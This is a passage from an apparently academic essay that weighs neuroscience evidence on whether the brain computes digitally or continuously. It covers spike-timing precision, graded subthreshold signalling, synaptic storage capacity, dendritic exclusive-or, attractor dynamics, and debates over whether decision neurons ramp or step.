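In the same voltage recording, the firing rate can be analog in Maley's sense, the exact gaps between spikes are continuous, and the time slots, each with or without a spike, look like a string of binary digits. Whether the signal is digital therefore depends on which changes in the spike train affect the next cell.

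A fine timing code could carry far more information than a rate code. If a 100-millisecond window is divided into 1-millisecond slots, with at most one spike per slot, four spikes can be arranged in about 3.9 million ways. With 10-millisecond slots, there are only 210 arrangements. A rate code treats all these patterns as the same signal because each contains four spikes.

Instead of either code, some synapses seem to use a count of spikes, which is discrete but not a string of digits. *Action potential counting at giant mossy fiber terminals gates information transfer* (2018) reports that certain large axon endings in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, count the spikes in a burst and use the count to trigger firing in the next cell.

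### How precisely a neuron repeats its spikes

A neuron can use a fine timing code only if it spikes at nearly the same times whenever it receives the same input. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested whether neurons in slices of rat cortex do this. They blocked the synapses with drugs so that each neuron's only input was the current they injected through an electrode, and they repeated each current up to 25 times.

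When the current was steady for 0.9 seconds, the neurons fired nearly the same number of spikes on each trial, but their timing drifted. The standard deviation across trials was about 0.6 milliseconds for the first spike and about 31 milliseconds for the last. Mainen and Sejnowski then added random fluctuations that resembled the combined input from many synapses, and repeated them exactly on every trial. With this input, the spikes stayed aligned across trials to the end. In each of the ten cells, under the best conditions, nearly all spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation of less than a millisecond.

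Spike timing probably varies more under a steady current because the voltage approaches the threshold slowly, so a tiny disturbance can shift the moment of crossing by a lot. When the voltage rises suddenly, it crosses the threshold quickly, and disturbances shift the timing less. Consistent with this, spikes became less precise when the fluctuations were slower. Mainen and Sejnowski estimated that a typical spike followed a sudden input equal to about ten small synaptic inputs within 10 milliseconds.

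Mainen and Sejnowski's experiment shows that the machinery that produces spikes adds little noise. The irregular firing of neurons in a living brain could therefore be a precise response to irregular input, though many researchers had taken it as a sign that only averages over many neurons carry information. But the experiment did not show that other neurons use this precision, and it was done with the synapses blocked, which probably removed the largest source of noise.

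*The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* uses a detailed computer model of a hippocampal neuron to estimate how much synapses affect the precision of spike timing. Noise in the channels that produce spikes made spike timing vary by at most 0.15 milliseconds, while the random release of chemical transmitter at synapses made it vary by 2.5 milliseconds on average. With all sources of noise switched on, the variation averaged about 3 milliseconds, ranging from 0.2 when the voltage rose steeply to 10 when it rose very slowly.

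Spike times can also shift suddenly when the input changes gradually, as with Kelso's wagging fingers. *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics* describes experiments in which researchers gradually increased the size of the fluctuations they injected into cortical neurons. The spike times hardly moved over wide ranges of fluctuation size, but at certain values a small increase shifted them a lot, and the neuron produced several distinct patterns in response to the same input.

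Some neurons in living animals give responses that look almost binary. In the auditory cortex of anaesthetised animals, excitatory neurons in one layer respond to a short tone with one spike or none, which researchers have named "binary coding". *Synaptic Basis for the Generation of Response Variation in Auditory Cortex* describes a cell that failed to fire on 2 of 11 presentations of its preferred tone. The spike's arrival time still varied from trial to trial, so the response is binary only if timing does not matter. Russo, Stanley and Najafi (2025) found in *Spike reliability is cell type specific and shapes excitation and inhibition* that reliability differs between types of neuron, so no single figure applies to the whole cortex.

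### Signals below the threshold

Some neurons communicate without spikes. In the retina, the light receptors and most of the cells between them and the optic nerve signal with graded voltages. The larger the voltage change, the more the cell alters its release of transmitter. Some neurons in small invertebrates do the same. Comparisons have found that graded signals transmit information more efficiently than spikes, but they fade with distance.

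Other neurons are connected by electrical synapses, channels that let current flow directly from one cell into another. Gebicke-Haerter (2023), in *The computational power of the human brain*, calls these connections fundamentally analog. Current usually flows through them in both directions, and they transmit slow voltage changes better than brief spikes.

Most neurons in the cortex rely on spikes to send signals to other cells. Two studies in 2006 showed that a neuron's voltage below the spike threshold can change how much a spike transmits. Neuroscientists had long assumed that this voltage mattered only because it determined when the next spike would occur.

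Alle and Geiger (2006), in *Combined Analog and Action Potential Coding in Hippocampal Mossy Fibers*, recorded from the large endings of mossy fibres, axons in the hippocampus, in slices of rat brain. When they stimulated the inputs to these neurons too weakly to cause a spike, a graded voltage change still travelled down the axon. It was about 4 millivolts high some 0.7 millimetres from the cell body. By itself, it had no detectable effect on the next cell, but if a spike followed 10 to 20 milliseconds after its peak, the current in the next cell was on average 1.43 times as large as after a spike alone.

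In *Modulation of intracortical synaptic potentials by presynaptic somatic membrane potential*, Shu, Hasenstaub and colleagues (2006) found a similar effect in the prefrontal cortex of ferrets. They recorded from 28 pairs of neighbouring neurons in brain slices, in which one neuron sent signals to the other. They held the sending neuron at its resting level of about −62 millivolts, or raised it to just below its threshold of about −48 millivolts, and then triggered a spike. In 18 of the 28 pairs, the higher voltage significantly increased the receiving neuron's response, with a median increase of 29 per cent.

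The mechanism may differ between synapses. Shu and colleagues found that the voltage changed the height and duration of the spike in the axon, while Alle and Geiger found no detectable change in the spike's shape. In both cases, transmission still required a spike, but the graded voltage helped determine the size of the signal. This contradicts the simplest digital picture, in which every spike along a given axon has the same effect.

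The influence of the graded voltage depends on distance. In the mossy fibres, the voltage fell to about 37 per cent of its value every 0.43 millimetres. At that rate, less than 1 per cent would remain after 2 millimetres, so distant cells would receive only the spike. Many connections in the cortex are shorter than 2 millimetres.

Both teams worked with slices, so researchers still need to measure how large the effect is in a working brain. New methods should make this easier. *All-optical voltage interrogation for probing synaptic plasticity in vivo* (2025) describes a method for stimulating neurons with light in awake mice while a fluorescent protein makes voltage changes visible, including those below the firing threshold. The method works in individual dendrites and lets researchers return to the same cells over long periods.

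### Chemical modulation

The same input can have different effects on a neuron at different times. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin make neurons more or less excitable and can strengthen or weaken their synapses. *Primary cilia and neural computation* (Teoh, Arinjay and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that some of this happens at the primary cilium, a tiny antenna-like structure on most neurons that carries receptors for several of these chemicals.

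*State-dependent modulation of spiny projection neurons controls levodopa-induced dyskinesia* (2025) reports an example from a mouse model of Parkinson's disease treated with levodopa, a drug the brain converts into dopamine. The synapses from the cortex onto one type of neuron deep in the brain weakened while the drug was active and strengthened when it wore off. The number of synapses seemed to stay the same, so the drug probably changed the strength of existing connections.

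This differs from the 1943 model, in which the wiring never changes and small shifts in a threshold make no difference. It is weaker evidence for continuity, because an average over many synapses can change smoothly even if each synapse moves between a few fixed strengths.

### Packets and switches

When a spike reaches the end of an axon, each vesicle there, a small packet of transmitter, either releases its contents or doesn't. Lin, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Number and relative abundance of synaptic vesicles in functionally distinct priming states*, studied a type of giant synapse in the auditory pathway of rats. They could explain why some of these synapses are much stronger than others by the number of vesicles at each stage of readiness for release, without assuming that a fully prepared vesicle was more likely to release its contents at one synapse than at another. The strength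 of a synapse can therefore look graded even though it depends on a count of discrete packets.

A graded change in strength can also act as a switch. Vyleta, Borges-Merjane and Jonas (2016), in *Plasticity-dependent, full detonation at hippocampal mossy fiber–CA3 pyramidal neuron synapses*, stimulated single mossy fibre endings in rat brain slices. One spike normally did not make the next cell fire, but it reliably did after a period of intense activity had temporarily strengthened the synapse. The synapse only had to become strong enough to push the next cell over its threshold, so it did not need two separate strengths.

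Most synapses are much weaker than that, and some become weaker as an animal grows up. *Developmental emergence of sparse and structured synaptic connectivity* (2026) reports measurements of connections between neurons in the hippocampal region CA3, which the mossy fibres also reach. A single connection raised the next cell's voltage by an average of 1.94 millivolts at about one week of age, but by only 0.59 millivolts at six to seven weeks. A few inputs may be enough to trigger a spike in young animals, whereas cells in older animals have to add up many.

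### How many sizes a synapse can have

If synapses store memories in their strength, the number of distinct strengths a synapse can reliably hold limits how much it can store. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated this number from the size of dendritic spines, the small knobs on which most excitatory synapses sit. A larger spine generally has a stronger synapse.

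Researchers reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and measured the 287 spines that lay completely inside it. The largest had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. To find out how precisely the brain sets these sizes, they looked for places where one axon made two synapses on the same dendrite. The two synapses in such a pair have received the same spikes and belong to the same receiving cell, so they would be equal in size if experience determined size exactly. The researchers found 17 pairs, including some from two other animals. The volumes within a pair typically varied by only 8.3 per cent of their mean, compared with 39 per cent for synapses from the same axon on different dendrites.

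Bartol and colleagues then calculated how many sizes would fit into the 60-fold range if an ideal observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 per cent of the time. Because the error is a constant percentage, neighbouring sizes must differ by a constant ratio of about 1.17. About 26 sizes fit, since 1.17²⁶ ≈ 59, and a choice among 26 sizes carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. If the observer has to be right 76 per cent of the time, about 23 fit.

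Synapses may vary continuously in size even though only 26 sizes can be told apart. Similarly, people's heights vary continuously, but someone who can judge height to the nearest 2 centimetres can sort adults into about 30 groups. As in Maass and Orponen's theorem, noise limits how many sizes a synapse can usefully have. A digital model could therefore record the size of such a synapse in five bits and lose very little information that the brain could reliably use.

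A single spike reveals much less than 4.7 bits about the synapse, because transmitter release is so unreliable. If each spike has a probability p of causing release, the number of spikes needed to average the variation down to 8.3 per cent is

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²).

For p = 0.1 this gives about 1,300 spikes, which take about 22 minutes at one spike per second. Bartol and colleagues concluded that a synapse must average its activity over minutes to set its size so precisely.

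Later estimates differ, mostly because they use different methods. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same hippocampal tissue and found 24 distinguishable sizes, with a standard error of about 5. This gives 4.59 bits if all sizes are equally common, and 4.1 bits at the observed frequencies. They concluded that synapses are not simple on/off switches. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023) estimates only 1.9 to 3.4 bits (about 4 to 10 states) for spines across several mammalian brains, and 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the rat hippocampus.

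All these figures describe the information someone could read directly from the synapses. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that a network has to retrieve the information through the firing of its neurons, which is harder. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* calculates that when a neuron has few synapses, the information each can store hardly depends on how many different strengths it can take, but when a neuron has many synapses, extra strengths do add capacity.

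The best evidence for discrete synaptic strengths comes from the cortex. In the 2000s some neuroscientists suggested that spines came in two kinds, one for learning and one for memory, but measurements showed no gap between them. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) looked for a gap among synapses connecting a single type of neuron in the visual cortex of a mouse. Their sizes fitted a model in which each synapse is either small or large, with graded variation on top. Two synapses connecting the same pair of cells tended to be both small or both large, but their graded variation did not match.

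This pattern would make sense if learning switches a synapse between two states and other influences then vary its size. It is hard to reconcile with the close match that Bartol and colleagues found, unless the hippocampus and the visual cortex differ or the 17 pairs Bartol's team measured were unusual. Electron microscopy requires dead tissue, so these researchers could not watch a synapse change from small to large and had to infer how synapses change from their sizes at one moment.

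### Exclusive-or in a dendrite

A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, because a second excitatory input never stops it from firing. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found a part of the human neuron without this limitation. They placed one electrode at a neuron's cell body and another on its main dendrite, using cortical tissue surgically removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours.

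The dendrites produced spikes of their own, which depended on calcium. Unlike ordinary spikes, these were largest when the current just reached the threshold and shrank when it was stronger. If I₀ is the threshold current, the height A of the dendritic spike at a stronger current I was roughly

A = A₀ exp(−(I − I₀) / (0.39 I₀)),

where A₀ is the height at the threshold. At twice the threshold current, the formula gives only about 8 per cent of the full height.

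Suppose two groups of synapses each supply just enough current to reach the threshold. If neither group is active, there is no dendritic spike. If only one is active, the spike is large, and if both are, it nearly disappears. A cell that responds only to large dendritic spikes therefore computes the exclusive-or of the two inputs.

Gidon and colleagues showed the exclusive-or (XOR) computation in a computer model of the neuron, with 25 synapses in each of two groups. In the tissue, they injected current rather than activating two separate sets of synapses, but some recordings come close to showing XOR. In 4 of 12 suitable cells, more current into the dendrite led to fewer spikes at the cell body, and one cell fired at 260 and 275 picoamperes but not at lower or higher currents. In 20 of 37 cells, the dendritic spikes never made the cell body fire, so the result of the computation may often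 stay in the dendrite. Matthew Larkum, the senior researcher, said in a news report republished by ECN Berlin that information was still missing about how these dendrites "operate when the whole brain is active".

Here a graded response performs a logical operation, which also shows that one neuron can do the work of several threshold units. Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, goes further and compares the processing capacity of a single neuron to that of an entire artificial network of the 1990s. If this is right, a machine could still imitate the brain, but it would need many more simple units than the brain has neurons.

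### From the parts to the whole

The all-or-none spike led McCulloch and Pitts to treat neurons as binary logical devices. According to *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems*, the neuroscientist Walter Freeman called this a "basic misunderstanding of brain function". Graded signals can be misread in the same way. When reports of the 2006 findings described neurons as both digital and analog, Piccinini objected in *Is the Brain Digital or Analog?* that the words were not being used as they are in computer science. A system needs more than graded signals to be an analog computer, and more than pulses to be a digital one.

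The same kind of transistor can act as a switch in a computer or a smooth amplifier in a radio, depending on the circuit around it. Similarly, discrete parts can form a system that is graded for practical purposes. If each of 1,000 neurons fires once or not at all, the share that fires can take 1,001 values, and a cell that receives input from all of them may respond to that share regardless of which neurons fired.

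*Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* proposes looking for a base layer, a level of organisation at which the current state determines the next one regardless of finer details. In a computer chip, this is the level of transistors that are on or off. In the brain, the paper places it above the single neuron, in the joint activity of groups of neurons. If so, the graded voltage that Shu and colleagues measured affects thinking only when it changes a group's activity. Researchers could test this by altering the voltage in an animal's neurons without changing their spikes, then checking whether the group's activity and the animal's behaviour changed.

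## Recordings from groups of neurons during memory and decisions

When neuroscientists record from many neurons at once, they often treat the group's activity as a single point. If three neurons are firing at 12, 5 and 30 spikes per second, their activity is the point (12, 5, 30) in a space with one dimension per neuron. As the rates change, the point moves. With 300 neurons, the space has 300 dimensions, which nobody can picture, but the calculations are the same.

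The point usually stays in a small part of this space. If one neuron always fires twice as fast as another, all the points for that pair lie on a straight line, and one number gives the position on it. If the second neuron speeds up and then slows down while the first keeps speeding up, the line is curved, but one number is still enough. Researchers therefore look for a few numbers that account for the firing of hundreds of cells, and for an equation that describes how those numbers change.

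The movement tends to look smooth partly because of how researchers calculate firing rates. For example, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, counted spikes in 10-millisecond intervals and then blurred the counts with a filter several times as wide, which makes any spike train look continuous. Where the point comes to rest, and what happens when something pushes it away, are more informative than whether its movement looks smooth.

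### A smooth equation with two resting states

Suppose a single variable x obeys the equation

x′ = x − x³.

The variable x can take any value and changes continuously, yet it nearly always settles at 1 or −1. The right side of the equation is zero when x is −1, 0 or 1, so x can rest at any of these values. Between 0 and 1 the right side is positive, so x rises towards 1. Above 1 it is negative, so x falls back towards 1. Below 0, x moves towards −1 in the same way. The states 1 and −1 are therefore attractors, while the slightest disturbance moves x away from 0.

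| Starting value | After 1 unit of time | After 3 units | After 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.26 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After five units of time, hardly anything is left of the starting value except its sign.

The variable x behaves like a ball rolling slowly through a landscape of height x⁴/4 − x²/2, with valleys at −1 and 1 separated by a hill that rises 1/4 above them. An input u tilts the landscape and changes the equation to x′ = x − x³ + u. If x is at −1 and an input of 0.3 arrives, x moves to about −0.79 and returns when the input stops. An input above about 0.385 removes the left valley. If such an input lasts long enough, x crosses to the right valley and stays there after the input stops, so this continuous system works like a light switch.

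Neuroscientists call separate resting states like these discrete attractors. A continuous attractor is a whole line, ring or surface of resting states. The simplest example has two variables, with x′ = 0 and y′ = −y. A push in the y direction dies away, but a push in the x direction lasts, so the system can store any value of x. It also stores errors. If noise turns a remembered direction by 1 degree, randomly left or right, every 10 milliseconds, the typical error after one second (100 steps) is √100 = 10 degrees. Discrete attractors correct small errors, but they store only which resting state the system has settled into.

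### Continuous attractors in flies, rats and mice

A fruit fly tracks its heading with a ring of neurons in the centre of its brain. One patch of the ring is active at a time. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024), this patch moves round the ring as the fly turns, even in darkness, and stays still when the fly stops. *Coordination through Inhibition* (2021) explains how such a ring can work. Neighbouring neurons excite one another, which keeps the patch active without input, and inhibition across the whole ring stops it from spreading. Other neurons push the patch clockwise or anticlockwise when the fly turns.

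Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by using light to activate neurons at a different place on the ring while a tethered fly was flying. The artificial patch of activity replaced the natural one, and the circuit then maintained it and moved it in the usual way. This is stronger evidence than a recording alone because it shows that the circuit can hold a heading the experimenters chose.

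In rats, the best evidence comes from grid cells, each of which fires at places that form a repeating hexagonal pattern. Cells whose patterns have the same spacing and orientation form a module. When the rat has crossed one tile of the pattern, the module returns to the same joint state, as if the rat had left the tile at one edge and re-entered it at the opposite edge. Joining the opposite edges of a flat tile makes the surface of a doughnut, or torus. If the connections between the cells form a continuous attractor, the point that represents the module's activity should stay on such a surface.

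Gardner and colleagues recorded 66 to 189 grid cells in each of six modules from three rats. To identify the shape, they drew a small ball around every recorded point, enlarged the balls until they merged, and noted which holes lasted longest. A doughnut gives one connected piece, two loops (one around the ring and one around the tube) and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed this pattern while the rats searched for food in an open box. The doughnut also appeared when the rats were asleep and not moving through any space, in five modules during rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. Gardner and colleagues concluded that connections within the module produce the shape, though they did not rule out a contribution from the cells' inputs.

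*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports the same doughnut shape in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed, so the shape can appear without the animals exploring a two-dimensional area. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that brain rhythms play a key role in producing the shape, so it may not directly reflect how the cells are connected.

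Researchers have found it hard to disturb exactly the neurons that form a continuous attractor in mammals. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, did this in the hypothalamus of mice that were watching other mice fight. When they stimulated neurons to move the activity along the line attractor, it stayed at its new position, and more pulses moved it further. When they pushed it off the line, it quickly returned. The equations x′ = 0 and y′ = −y predict these two responses.

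Even these experiments cannot show that a ring or line is perfectly smooth. If it had hundreds of very shallow valleys, noise would carry the activity across them and the recordings would look much the same. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* argues that a handful of precisely tuned neurons can hold a continuous value, although a ring that small might be expected to have only a few resting positions.

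### Discrete attractors in frontal cortex

Inagaki and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete attractor dynamics underlies persistent activity in the frontal cortex*, studied mice that had to remember during a short delay whether to lick left or right. In a frontal region that plans movements, the neurons' combined activity moved towards one of two endpoints during the delay. When the researchers briefly disturbed the region with light, the activity usually returned to the endpoint it had been approaching. Occasionally it went to the other one instead, and the mouse then tended to lick in the wrong direction.

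The equation x′ = x − x³ behaves the same way. After a push, x returns to its original stable value if it has not crossed zero, and moves to the other stable value if it has. On a line attractor, the activity would have stayed near where the disturbance left it. But the mice had only two actions to remember, so the result does not show that frontal cortex stores everything in separate states.

People's memory for graded quantities does not fit a purely discrete account. Brennan and Proekt (2023), in *Attractor dynamics with activity-dependent plasticity capture human working memory across time scales*, tested people's memory after several delays. A model with a fixed set of discrete attractors could approximate the results for one delay, but not for all of them at once. After longer delays, people's responses contained more information about what they had seen than such a model could store.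 The model fit the results once recent activity could change its connections.

Other recordings suggest that groups of neurons pass through a series of fairly stable states. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which monkeys compared two vibrations. When the comparison was harder, neurons in motor and premotor cortex took longer to enter a new state. *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* argues that thinking should be characteristically discrete, because brains have to divide experience into episodes and categories. The two-valley equation weakens this argument, because it sorts inputs into two categories but has no discrete parts.

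### Do decision neurons ramp or jump?

The longest dispute of this kind concerns monkeys that watch a cloud of moving dots, decide which of two directions it is moving in overall, and look at a target on that side. Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, seem to fire gradually faster before one choice and gradually slower before the other. The change is quicker when the motion is clearer. Many researchers concluded that these neurons add up evidence by drift-diffusion, in which a noisy running total drifts towards one answer until it reaches a limit.

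A single trial is too noisy to show whether a neuron's firing rate ramps. At 30 spikes per second, a neuron fires three spikes on average in a tenth of a second, and if spikes occur at random, the count typically varies by nearly two. Researchers therefore average over many trials, which can create a ramp that is absent from the individual trials. In the following example, a neuron's rate jumps once per trial from 10 to 50 spikes per second, at a different time on each trial.

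| | 100 ms | 300 ms | 500 ms | 700 ms | 900 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Trial 2 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Trial 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Trial 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Average | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

A neuron that climbed steadily from 10 to 50 on every trial would have the same average.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, compared the two possibilities using the spikes from individual trials. They fitted two models to each of 40 LIP neurons whose average firing rates ramped. In one model, the firing rate followed drift-diffusion up to a limit, and in the other it jumped once, up or down, at a random time. The jumping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better. The direction of the jump also predicted the monkey's choice better than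 the number of spikes did, although the researchers had not used the choices to fit the model.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in their *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, raised three objections. If neurons jumped when the monkey made up its mind, the jumps should be obvious when trials are lined up by the moment of decision. They were not obvious in experiments where monkeys could respond at any time. In another experiment, monkeys saw a sequence of shapes that each counted as evidence for one side, and LIP neurons changed their firing rate by a graded amount with each shape. Shadlen and colleagues also considered the comparison between jumps and ramps unfair, because the jump could happen at any time while the ramp always had to start at the same time.

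Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016) replied in their *Response to Comment* that they had claimed only that jumps were a better statistical description of most of these spike trains. This claim is narrower than the title of their first paper may suggest, but it was also open to question. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, pointed out that the ramping model had an upper limit but no lower one. When evidence favoured the other side, the modelled rate kept falling until the neuron was almost silent, whereas real LIP neurons level off at about 10 spikes per second. They ran the original analysis on simulated ramping neurons, and it identified the ramps correctly, with one exception. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same simulated neurons, the analysis strongly favoured jumps.

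Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, gave the ramping model a minimum firing rate and let its output level off. With these changes, the ramping model accounted for about as many neurons as the jumping model. But for many neurons the fitted ramp was so noisy that it was hard to distinguish from a jump. Zoltowski and colleagues concluded that ramping and jumping may be less distinct than their names imply.

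### Decisions in whole groups of neurons

In *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, Talluri and Nienborg (2024) compare recording from one neuron at a time to working out how a flock of birds turns by watching one bird. Recording from a group was hard in LIP because neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field are not next to one another. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used new probes to record from many LIP neurons at once. Their results support drift-diffusion at the level of the group on single trials.

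This need not contradict Latimer and colleagues, who had suggested that a group of neurons might ramp while its members jump. If we treat the four trials in the table as four neurons on one trial, their average ramps from 10 to 50. A cell that receives input from all four can respond to this average, so the ramp is not an artefact of the analysis. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* (2022) describes a model network in which the group's activity ramps while individual neurons jump.

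Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, analysed recordings from two monkeys that judged whether a checkerboard had more red or more green squares and then touched a target. They assumed that a single variable x moves downhill through a landscape while noise pushes it about, as in the two-valley example. They inferred the landscape's shape from the recordings instead of choosing between ramps and jumps in advance. Each neuron could also respond to x in its own way, so one might fire fastest at a middle value and another at an extreme.

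The landscapes were similar for nearly all the neurons. A fairly even slope led down from the starting point to the correct choice, and a single hill lay between the starting point and the wrong one. On this account, x moves smoothly down the slope when the monkey chooses correctly, and an error happens when noise carries x over the hill. The slope was steeper and the hill higher for easy checkerboards. The model predicted one monkey's choices from the activity of a whole group of neurons with a median accuracy of about 90 per cent, and the other's with about 73 per cent, even though the researchers had not used the choices to fit it. The landscape matched that of a simulated network with two discrete attractors, and differed from both the simple ramp and the simple jump.

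In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied rats that heard clicks from both sides and turned towards the side with more. They recorded hundreds of neurons at a time in frontal cortex and the striatum, a region deeper in the brain. At first each click pushed the group's activity in one direction, so the activity followed the evidence. Later the activity turned sharply in a nearly perpendicular direction, and new clicks hardly affected it. Luo and colleagues suspected that this turn marks when the rat makes up its mind.

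They tested this with the rats' behaviour by estimating the time of the turn on each trial, which was possible on about 35 per cent of trials, and measuring how much the clicks before and after it influenced the choice. Clicks before the turn influenced the choice, but the influence of later clicks dropped abruptly to zero. Because the turn came at very different times on different trials, the drop looked gradual when the researchers lined up the trials by the start of the sound. Averaging over trials also made the group's path through its state space look like a smooth curve.

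A simple model reproduced both ramping and jumping neurons by having them follow the same decision but take part in different stages of it. The model adds up the clicks in a running total, z, until z reaches a limit. Each neuron has one weight for z before that moment and another afterwards. Suppose z rises from 0 to a limit of 10. If both weights are 2, the neuron's firing rate rises gradually by 20 spikes per second and stays there. If the first weight is 0 and the second is 2, the rate does not change until z reaches its limit and then jumps by 20. The actual model also keeps rates from becoming negative.

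Genkin's team found one variable with a curved path, while Luo's team needed two dimensions and found a sharp turn. They studied different animals, brain regions and tasks, so both could be right. The accounts may also be closer than they sound, because a turn between two straight directions is similar to a bend in a single curve. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to report first that they had decided and only later what they had decided. LIP represented the decision differently under these demands, which is a further reason not to generalise from one task.

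### Places in a sequence

To remember a sequence, the brain must store the order of its items. In *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained monkeys to remember a short sequence of places on a screen and reproduce it after a delay. During the delay, the activity of thousands of prefrontal neurons was close to a sum of parts, one for each position in the sequence. Each part occupied its own subspace, a small set of directions within the state space, and its location in that subspace corresponded to the place remembered for that position.

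In a simplified example, coordinates 1 and 2 of the state hold the first item and coordinates 3 and 4 hold the second, with "up" written as (0, 1) and "right" as (1, 0). "Up, then right" is (0, 1, 1, 0), and "right, then up" is (1, 0, 0, 1). A neuron can contribute to both positions. For example, a neuron whose rate is 20 plus 5 times coordinate 2 plus 3 times coordinate 3 fires at 28 for the first sequence and 20 for the second. Xie and colleagues found that the subspaces were spread over large, overlapping groups of neurons, and that the same scheme worked for sequences they had not used to find it.

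This is very similar to Smolensky's tensor products, with the position in the sequence as the role and the place on the screen as the filler. Tian and colleagues (2024) then studied monkeys that sometimes had to reverse the order in their heads (*Mental programming of spatial sequences in working memory in the macaque frontal cortex*). The items moved from one subspace to the other, and two more subspaces held them temporarily on the way. Programmers swap the values of two variables in much the same way, by copying one into temporary storage.

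These are some of the most symbol-like processes recorded in animals. They support the idea that the brain combines reusable parts, as a language of thought requires, but not the idea that it uses digits. The positions in the sequence are discrete, but the activity within each subspace could vary continuously. The monkeys chose from a fixed set of places, so the experiments do not show whether the code could represent places in between.

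The neuroscientist Tianming Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, proposes that sensory and motor areas work with continuous quantities, another system works with discrete symbols, and people become conscious of something when the brain translates it from the first format into the second. Yang predicts that activity patterns will change from graded similarity, in which similar things produce similar patterns, to sharp categories. This can be tested, but a continuous system would also produce this sharp change if it settled into one of several attractors.

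### What a fitted model can establish

Fitting models to recordings shows which of the tested models best describes the spikes. As the LIP dispute showed, the result can depend on a detail such as whether one model includes a minimum firing rate. A flexible method like Genkin's reduces this problem but still assumes that one variable is enough. *Movement controls bias decision-signal estimates across the brain* (2026) estimates that researchers need to record about 120 neurons together to tell ramps from jumps in a group on single trials, but the most in any one region of the large dataset it examines was 91. Its simulations also show that noisy ramps are easily mistaken for jumps, while true jumps are usually recognised.

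A model is more convincing when it predicts something that researchers did not use to build it, such as when clicks stop affecting the decision, or what happens when neural activity is pushed off its path. *Flexible categorization in perceptual decision making* (Prat-Ortega, Wimmer and colleagues, 2021) presents another such prediction. If decisions depend on discrete attractors, a longer or more variable stimulus should cause more changes of mind, so that late evidence comes to count more than early evidence. Behavioural data confirmed this shift, which drift-diffusion does not predict.

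Even with a perfect model, we might not be able to classify a circuit as simply discrete or simply continuous. Suppose we add noise to the two-valley equation, strong enough that the variance of x would grow by 0.1 per unit of time if there were no valleys. On average, x then stays in one valley for roughly 660 units of time, but takes only about five to settle there. A switch with two positions and a small chance of flipping would predict what the system will remember almost as well as the continuous equation, but we need the continuous equation to predict how long a decision takes or how large a push would reverse it. If the noise were five times as strong, x would wander back and forth over the hill between the valleys, and the two-position description would no longer work.

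The same circuit may also change from one kind of attractor to the other. *Flexible control of representational dynamics in a disinhibition-based model of decision-making* (2023) describes a model in which two groups of neurons receive inputs of different strength. In one setting, their activity preserves the ratio between the inputs after the inputs end. When certain cells reduce the inhibition within each group, the activity preserves only which input was stronger. If real circuits work like this, the same neurons could hold graded evidence during a decision and a discrete choice afterwards.

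## Theories that tie intuition to continuous processing

Even if the brain is continuous at every level, nothing follows about machines unless intuition depends on that continuity. The premise that intuition needs continuous processing can mean three different things:

1. In people, intuitive judgements come from continuous processes.
2. Anything with intuition must produce it by continuous processes.
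3. Digital hardware cannot support intuition.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. People's intuition could come from a continuous process even if a discrete one would work equally well, just as both Watt's governor and a digital controller can keep an engine steady. Even if intuition required a continuous process in every case, mathematical results on simulation suggest that digital hardware might still support it by simulating that process closely enough. The argument from continuity depends on the claim about digital hardware, but its supporters mostly offer evidence about people.

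### Dreyfus on brains and rules

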